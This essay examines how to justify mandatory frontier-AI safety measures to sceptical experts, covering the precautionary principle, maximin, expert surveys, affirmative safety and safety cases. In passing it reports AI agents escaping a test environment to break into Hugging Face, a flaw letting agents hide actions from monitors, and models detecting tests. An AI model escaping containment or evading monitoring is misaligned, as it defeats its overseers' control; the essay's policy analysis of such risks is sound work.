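# Justifying mandatory AI safety measures to sceptical experts

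## What the measures are and why experts resist them

A precautionary measure is a restriction or duty that takes effect before the harm it guards against has demonstrably occurred. It is mandatory if the people it binds cannot opt out. In artificial intelligence, such measures mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They guard against harms such as large cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control. Many of the people who must carry out these measures, or who lose access because of them, know the technology well, and many of these experts think the measures are unjustified.

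The argument intensified in 2026. In July, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reported that President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

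### From publication duties to moratoria

The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the most drastic.

| Measure | What it demands | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Publishing safety policies and test results | Developers of frontier models |
| Incident report | Telling an authority about serious failures | Developers, sometimes firms that deploy their models |
| Pre-deployment test | Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Developers, whose release has to wait |
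| Independent audit | Opening records and models to an outside examiner | Developers |
| Restricted access | Keeping a model or capability from all but approved users | Users, and the developer too if a government requires it |
| Licence | Getting permission before training or releasing a model | Anyone who wants to build such a model, newcomers included |
| Suspension order | Withdrawing a model or halting work on it | The developer that the order names |
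| Moratorium | Stopping a whole class of activity | Everyone within the jurisdiction |

The order is rough because a measure's details matter more than its name. An audit that a developer must pass before release is effectively a licence, and a suspension that ends after a quick repair may cost less than a year of testing.

By autumn 2026, almost the whole range of measures was under discussion in the United States. The Indian Express reported that US senators were considering proposals to make frontier developers demonstrate their safety measures and submit models to government-backed testing, and to let courts block the worst cases. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.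 A bill that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026 would instead pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. It had not become law by the November elections, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*.

Licensing is an older proposal. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, borrowed the scheme from virus research, where laboratories handle a pathogen of unknown lethality at the highest biosafety level. Expert committees would sort AI risks into levels, and a developer could build a more advanced system only once experts had identified countermeasures for its level.

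Governments impose most of these measures on developers, but developers also impose measures on their users. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its systems had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company conceded that such research could also contribute to vaccines and treatments, Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reported. For a virologist with a legitimate project, that refusal is as binding as a statute and usually harder to contest, because the terms of service don't give users the recourse that developers have against governments in court. Measures imposed on a developer can also affect its users. The June 2026 suspension order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline named the developer and cut off its customers.

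A developer's promise to restrain itself belongs in neither group, because the developer can take it back. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* noted that in 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

### Four doubts

The sceptical experts come from several fields. Machine-learning researchers build and study the models, and a restriction can cut off their access to them. Security professionals look for weaknesses in software with the same techniques as attackers, so a safeguard against attackers tends to block them too. Open-source developers publish models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so for them "restricted access" means not publishing at all. Policy scholars study whether rules can bind anyone in practice. Opinions differ within each group. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks,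 a company that sells cybersecurity, credited Amodei with persuading people in one week that cybersecurity matters, which Arora had argued for eight years.

Some sceptics doubt that the danger is real. Speaking of the extinction forecasts, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, insists that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, makes a narrower point in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He says a design for a virus is far from a working virus, because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly must all be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a cleverer system tricking a person into building the pathogen. The system would then have someone to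 do the physical work, but that person would still face the difficulties Xing describes. Evidence about what a particular model can do could persuade Khlaaf or Xing, if it came from a test that could have disproved the claim.

Evidence that AI is dangerous won't persuade experts who already accept the danger but doubt the remedy. The US Treasury objected to a pause, Axios reported, because China would not pause. Proof that the technology is more dangerous than previously thought might even strengthen that objection, since falling behind would then matter more. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the bank OakNorth's business in India, told NDTV that curbs on data centres would hardly slow frontier AI in the near term, because the capacity already under construction will sustain it through 2028. Tests required only before public release would also miss systems kept for internal use. *AI Researchers'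 Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve the systems with the most advanced coding or research abilities for such use. To answer these doubts, a justification has to explain whom the measure reaches, how anyone would check compliance, and what rivals would do in the meantime.

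Some experts also resist a measure because they distrust whoever proposes it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it frightens governments into rules that keep competitors out. According to The Indian Express, his evidence is the misuse research that the company publishes alongside its new systems, so more research from Anthropic would only give him more evidence. Answering this doubt requires evidence from people who gain nothing from the rule, or a rule that visibly burdens its sponsor.

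The last doubt concerns procedure, and a sceptic can hold it even after accepting the rest of the case. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, complains that AI-safety thinking lets a small group that claims special knowledge restrict everyone else. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, but opposes restrictions that give established laboratories control of the frontier. Both objections stand even if the danger is real, so the reply to them is procedural fairness: notice, reasons, a hearing, a chance to remedy the fault and a way to appeal.

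Experts can hold one of these doubts without the others, which is the practical reason for keeping them separate. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages for doom are "absolutely unscientific", and in the same interview urged governments to regulate in an agile way. An official who mistook him for an opponent of regulation and sent him more forecasts would lose an ally. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, holds two doubts at once. He told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are unsound, and that the laboratories find them tempting because they help with recruiting.

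### Obeying and believing

Compliance means doing what a measure requires, even if one disagrees with it. Credibility means that experts believe the stated reasons for the measure and will believe the same source next time. Penalties can produce compliance without credibility. For example, an engineer who doesn't believe the reasons for incident reporting will file the report by the deadline but leave out a near miss that the form doesn't mention.

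OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, shows that a safety measure can be enforced successfully and still fail to persuade people that it was needed. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, the company withheld the largest version for fear of spam, propaganda and deceptive content. The restriction held because outsiders did not have the model. About nine months later, OpenAI released it in full and said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The Indian Express noted that critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that the laboratories exaggerate. That inference is weak, because an absence of misuse during a staged release is consistent with both needless and successful caution, but it still damaged the credibility of the next warning.

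Anthropic's leaders evidently believe in the danger, yet the company dropped its pledge to halt. According to Prothom Alo, the company argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it stopped alone. So persuading experts that a danger is real may barely change what they do if the rule binds only those who are persuaded.

### How far experts disagree

The best-known measurement comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. After removing those it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

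Respondents to one question estimated the chance that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Individual answers can be far from the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that they ranged from 0% to 100% in an earlier round.

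Experts agree more on whether the risk deserves attention than on what to do about it. In the 2024 answers to AI Impacts' survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% current and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. This question was about preferred pace, and someone who would like a slower pace may still object to a government enforcing it.

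These figures call for caution. Nine in ten of those invited did not respond. For the 2023 round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits they could check, but worried people may still have been more likely to answer. The wording of questions also changes the results greatly. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same odds on the full automation of all occupations only by 2098. A more basic problem is that nobody has a track record in forecasting artificial general intelligence, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers the experts' calibration hard to establish.

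The survey's other limit is its age. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication and predate the events of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, guesses that the numbers would be higher today. He uses the survey to answer the doubt about motives, pointing out that most respondents are academics without company ties and that over half of them see a serious risk. This refutes the idea that only companies say there is a serious risk. But the survey can hardly test his stronger claim, that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders, because staff of the frontier companies publish less and are probably under-represented in it. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical than frontier-laboratory researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities, but this is a hint at most, because their 182 invitations led to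 only 25 interviews.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the same study, run in summer 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a competing survey, puts the response rate at 4%. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can put extinction at 10% when asked for a number and name disinformation when asked what worries her. AI Impacts' respondents show the same ranking, with 83% finding the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who defends a measure by talking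 only about extinction therefore leaves out what most of these experts worry about first.

Fewer surveys cover researchers' views on regulation itself, and the clearest figures concern an unusual case, AI systems that have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 41% of AI researchers supported immediate regulation of such systems and 40% opposed it. Two thirds rejected outright bans, but 78% also rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems. Among members of the public, 66% supported immediate regulation. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about automated AI research and found that almost all favoured transparency, but they split over regulatory "red lines", limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments. Neither study is strong evidence alone, but both fit a pattern in which experts broadly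 support mild measures and divide over drastic ones.

More recent evidence is limited. The outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40% wanted frontier development slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which may describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. With so few respondents, either figure could be off by ten percentage points.

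Experts disagree less about who should act. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study run in late 2025, assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as one. But Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% of the foreign-policy experts they surveyed expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and that more than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change.

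## The case for acting before harm is proved

Advocates of precaution want governments to act before a serious accident forces them to, because some harms can't be undone. Since nobody can recall a released pathogen or a published model, they would rather risk imposing a pointless testing requirement, which a government could repeal after developers had lost some months and some money. They also argue that if only the harm itself can prove the danger, waiting for proof means accepting the first catastrophe.

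Safeguards also take time to prepare. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that policymakers are running out of time to set up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. A legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, and a regulator needs longer to hire people who can examine a frontier model. A government that waits until the danger is proved will therefore have no measure ready until some time afterwards.

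A third argument is that the measure should be mandatory because a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a loss many times that size. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would tolerate some expected damage from OpenAI's training experiments if the company could easily pay for it and did pay, but he calls unbounded damage "a very different situation".

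### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, and people use the name for two quite different commitments. The weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction, but an official still has to show that the threat is plausible and the measure is worth its cost.

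The strong form of the precautionary principle appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. They wanted precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and they placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. On the strictest reading, nobody may begin an activity until they have proved it safe.

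Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, needs only the weak form for most of his argument. He is a law professor responding to the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, and who hold that the state should not limit freedom based on contested beliefs. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law, and that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification using rough estimates. He concedes that regulation could still be unjustified if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms it prevents. His reply therefore rebuts the claim that AI's risks are too uncertain to regulate, but an expert could accept all of it and still object to a particular law.

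Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the duty to protect life. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope is disputed, and that most experts who warn of extinction don't call it likely. Their argument is weakest where it moves from "uncertainty is no excuse" to "states must act", because the first statement only rules out uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. Even if they are right, a duty to reduce the risk doesn't determine whether a government should demand incident reports or impose a moratorium.

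### The maximin rule

Maximin is a rule for choosing when the odds are unknown. The decision-maker takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without weighing probabilities. Tokson applies the rule to AI, arguing that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case, which he takes to be meaningful regulation.

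Maximin is absurd as a rule for all decisions. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard counterexample in 1975. A New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job gets a good job offer in Chicago but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so someone following maximin would stay in New York.

Defenders therefore confine the rule to cases that meet certain conditions. John Rawls set out three in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added that the outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable catastrophe could justify a policy. Harsanyi's traveller fails the first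 two conditions, because he can look up the crash rate and cares a great deal about the better job.

Maximin seems to suit AI because nearly everyone would find an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control unacceptable, and because it seems reasonable to distrust the probabilities, given how widely researchers' answers to AI Impacts vary. But Tokson makes that distrust harder to defend by arguing that experts can estimate extinction risk by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, that its goals diverge from human ones, and that the displaced species dies out. He cites precedents for each, such as programs that outplay people at chess, systems that found destructive shortcuts, and the many species that humans have wiped out. If the product is trustworthy, an official can weigh it against costs and doesn't need maximin. Tokson's best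 reply is that the estimates are good enough to show that the danger is realistic but too poor to weigh finely against costs. That position is coherent, but accepting it means giving little weight to the headline percentages.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. Lehane lists new medicines and stronger infrastructure among the possible benefits of advanced AI, and a new medicine would be important to a patient whose disease has no cure. Whether the condition holds depends on how much of the gain a measure takes away. Three months of testing only delays a medicine, whereas an indefinite moratorium might mean that the patient never gets it. Maximin is therefore a better argument for short delays than for the drastic measures people often use it to defend.

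### How likely the danger has to be

An official willing to use even rough probabilities can work out how likely a danger must be for a measure to be worth its cost. In an example with invented numbers, a measure costs 2 billion dollars. If the danger materialises, it causes a loss of 500 billion dollars, and the measure would prevent 40% of that loss.

Write *C* for the cost, *L* for the loss, *e* for the share of the loss that the measure prevents and *p* for the probability of the danger. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, society pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is cheaper when

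*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C* / (*eL*).

With these figures the bar is 2 / (0.4 × 500), or 1%. It rises to 2 / (0.02 × 500), or 20%, if the measure prevents only 2% of the loss, perhaps because most of the danger comes from developers abroad whom it doesn't reach.

| Invented case | Cost (billion dollars) | Possible loss (billion dollars) | Share prevented | Probability above which acting pays |
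|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective measure | 2 | 500 | 40% | 1% |
| Leaky measure | 2 | 500 | 2% | 20% |
| Effective but expensive measure | 20 | 500 | 40% | 10% |
| Leaky measure, far greater loss | 2 | 50,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

An expert who puts the danger at 10% would support the effective measure, because it saves an expected 20 billion dollars at a cost of 2 billion. She would oppose the leaky one, which costs the same but saves an expected 1 billion. She accepts the danger in both cases. To win her support for the leaky measure with a more frightening forecast, an official would have to raise her estimate from 10% to above 20%. Evidence that the measure prevents 5% of the loss instead of 2% would persuade her without changing her estimate, because the measure would then be worth its cost at any probability above 8%.

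Maximin leads to a different choice on the same figures. The worst-case loss is 500 billion without any measure, 302 billion with the effective measure and 492 billion with the leaky one, so a follower of maximin would adopt either measure rather than none. He would do so even if the chance of the danger were one in a million, which is why the condition about untrustworthy probabilities matters so much.

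The last row of the table shows why advocates so often argue from extinction. As the possible loss grows, the threshold for justifying a measure falls towards zero, and almost any measure is worthwhile if it does some good. Sceptics distrust this arithmetic, and they have a point, because it would justify nearly everything, including a crash programme to build advanced AI before a less careful rival does, if that also lowered the risk slightly. When the possible loss is enormous, the case for a measure depends almost entirely on whether it reduces the danger at all or increases it.

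The formula also leaves out whatever an official could learn by waiting, because it treats the decision as now or never.

### Moving the burden of proof to developers

The developer usually knows more than the official about how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, because it has the model, the training records and the engineers. Yet under an ordinary rule, the official must prove the danger, and the developer may proceed if the proof fails. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes reversing this burden. The regulator would set a limit for each serious risk, and the developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below it. The evidence can be technical, such as test results, findings about the model's internal workings and training records, or operational, such as the company's information security and its capacity to respond to an emergency.

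*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise proposes that governments decide which outcomes are intolerable and developers show that their models avoid them. The paper predicts that the rule would encourage developers to release models in phases and would reduce the regulatory burden on firms that build products on those models. Both effects are plausible, but neither has had a real test, because no government runs such a regime for frontier models.

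The most demanding version comes from *Taking control* (2023), which would prohibit AI development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer shows that its system is safe, well understood and controllable. Under the responsible scaling policies that some companies have adopted, a developer carries on until its own tests find a dangerous capability. *Taking control* argues that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since development continues by default. Yet it also admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until someone learns how, the requirement amounts to a ban on development above the threshold. A ban can be defended, and this one would at least give developers a strong reason to fund the missing research. But an expert who knows that no accepted method exists will conclude that anyone presenting the requirement as a simple request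 for proof is either naive or hiding a moratorium.

A limit on acceptable risk avoids part of this problem, because a developer doesn't have to prove that nothing can go wrong. The developer must still argue that the risk is low enough, and most advocates of affirmative safety propose using a safety case to do so.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted it. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments for AI, expects a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably out of reach and aims instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one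 that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

The author begins with a main claim specific enough to be shown false, such as "No agent in this training run will damage systems outside the test environment" rather than "The model is safe". The author then states the conditions under which the claim should hold, for instance that the environment has no internet connection. Next, the author splits the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, such as that agents can't get out, that monitors will notice an agent that tries, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs by hired attackers, the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors caught, or the results of emergency drills. Finally, someone else looks for ways the main claim could be false even if all the evidence is true.

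That search matters because safeguards can fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out and monitors miss 5% of break-outs. If an agent able to break out is no better than others at avoiding monitors, one run in 2,000 ends in an undetected escape. But a capable agent may well be good at both. If the monitors actually miss half of successful break-outs, the figure is one in 200. A reviewer who checks only the test results would miss this difference.

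*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists three obstacles to using safety cases. Developers have no settled way of writing them, nobody knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems, and neither companies nor regulators have enough people to review the arguments. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, add that AI researchers have borrowed the method without enough of the discipline that engineers developed for it. If a regulator demanded a convincing safety case for every future model, sometimes no developer could write one, but these problems are not a reason against writing safety cases for present models.

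### OpenAI's call for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier in a model's life than most proposals do. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The timing follows from the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, before release. OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard for AI.

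OpenAI's training safety guidelines focus on who can stop a training run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety argument for the run and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and a new finding that could invalidate it, such as a security vulnerability, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

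Other parts of OpenAI's guidelines protect the evidence about safety. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to keep unalterable records of what agents do and to track whether models detect that they are being tested. Any safety case needs this tracking, because good behaviour in a test proves little if the model detects the test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

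Thezvi thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. He doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known failure modes leaves out the unknown ones. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it. This amendment is sensible because near misses are usually the best evidence available before an accident.

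OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research later disclosed weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. A safety case that relied on those monitors would have looked sound to anyone without the evaluators' access.

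OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements had slowed its releases. The company also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work is meant to complement those cases. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

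All this still leaves the company to judge its own safety case, and it will not have to prove safety to anyone else until an outsider can reject that case. Lehane wants Congress to make developers demonstrate effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour. But when OpenAI proposed international technical standards later in September, it said they were not meant as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to write them into law. A further proposal would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this. The levels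 would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

### The European Commission's conditions

Governments have used precaution for decades in food, chemicals and public health, and the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) remains the best-known attempt to set rules for its use. The guidelines apply when the scientific evidence is inconclusive but a preliminary evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" (IFT Daily News, 2000). An authority must start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and state how uncertain the result is. If the concern remains, the authority may go as far as stopping a product's distribution or ordering its withdrawal, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary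 principle*. Any measure it chooses must meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for a pre-deployment test |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Fitting the measure to the chosen level of protection, with a total ban only where nothing less will do | Testing for the dangerous capability, not for every possible fault |
| Non-discrimination | Treating comparable situations alike | The same test for every model of similar capability, whoever built it |
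| Consistency | Matching the scope of measures in similar areas where the science is complete | No stricter a test than for a comparable, better-known danger |
| Costs and benefits | Comparing action with inaction, in the short and the long term | Counting delayed medicines and security tools as well as attacks prevented |
| Review | Revising the measure as new data arrive | Dropping or tightening the test when results come in |
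| Responsibility for evidence | Saying who must produce the missing science | Naming the developer, the regulator or a third party |

The Commission noted that the law already treats some products, such as medicines, as dangerous until their makers show otherwise. For other products, an authority may put the burden of proof on the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. Affirmative safety fits within these limits if it applies only to a few frontier models that meet a stated test of danger, but not if it requires every AI developer to prove safety.

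These conditions were written for risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, so they cover an engineered pathogen more naturally than a cyberattack on a bank. They are guidelines, and an official can nominally satisfy them with a thin analysis. But a sceptic can use them to request the preliminary evaluation, the comparison of costs or the date of the next review without having to prove that the danger is imaginary.

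### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known attack on the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considers the weak form sensible but close to a truism, and he calls the strong form paralysing. Every option carries some risk of serious harm, including regulation and doing nothing, so if such a risk is enough to forbid an option, all options are forbidden. Strict drug testing, for example, keeps dangerous medicines from patients but also delays good ones, and some people die waiting. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people fear vivid dangers and new technologies while overlooking the harm that restrictions can cause.

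While OpenAI was testing its defences during its September pause, its AI agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. A rule barring everyone from using such agents would have prevented misuse, but it would also have left the flaw in place for an attacker to find.

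Suppose the effective measure in the earlier invented example also brings a 5% chance of a 100-billion-dollar loss, because defenders get their tools too late. That adds 5 billion dollars to its expected cost and raises the probability of disaster needed to justify it from 1% to 3.5%, so the measure is harder to justify but could still be worthwhile. A strict follower of the strong principle can neither act nor wait, since either might cause serious harm. Maximin does give an answer, but an erratic one. If the side effect could cost more than 198 billion dollars, the worst case is worse with the measure than without it, and the rule switches to inaction however unlikely that side effect is.

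In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the paralysis Sunstein describes comes from leaving the principle vague, so that any conceivable harm counts against any option. In Steel's version, the user first sets how serious a harm must be and how much evidence of it is enough, and then picks a precaution in proportion to the threat. A proportionate precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same standard does not also rule it out. It should also be efficient, meaning that the user prefers the less costly of the consistent options.

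Suppose a government's standard is to act once tests show that a model can give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon. A three-month delay for safety testing would pass Steel's consistency check, because nobody has comparable evidence that such a delay causes mass casualties. An indefinite national moratorium might not pass. The US Treasury worries that China would not pause, which could also be catastrophic, and the government would have to examine the evidence for that harm by the same standard. If the evidence is equally good, the moratorium fails the check and the government must look for an alternative, such as an agreement that binds both countries.

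Steel's reply refutes the charge of incoherence, but it moves the dispute to the choice of evidential standard. An official can still cheat by demanding little evidence of the danger and much more evidence of the precaution's side effects. Gardiner answers the same objection by restricting precaution to cases that satisfy the conditions for maximin, which leaves most ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein is less hostile to precaution against catastrophe than his slogan suggests. In *Laws of Fear* he endorses an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, provided that regulators consider the costs of the precaution and the new risks it creates.

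## The case for waiting for evidence

Sunstein would allow precaution against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they conclude that governments should not restrict AI development to prevent one. They have since renamed their newsletter, which Tokson criticised, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people research them.

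### Why they distrust the percentages

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic usually points to similar past events, as an insurer does when it predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction through AI has no similar past events. Tokson uses the extinction of other species as a precedent, but Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions are no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

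Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of precedent. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate the risk from a giant one. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained and skilled in predicting world events, tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%, like the effective one in the earlier example, would be justified on the AI experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, although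 the organisers offered money for persuading others.

Trusting whoever has the best record doesn't help either. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Their scores would still hardly differ, because they would agree on almost everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

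This matters because of the political principle that Tokson disputes. Under that principle, a number without a method can't justify limiting people's freedom. If an official told developers to stop releasing open models because the risk is 10%, the developers could ask where the 10% came from. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wants the restriction.

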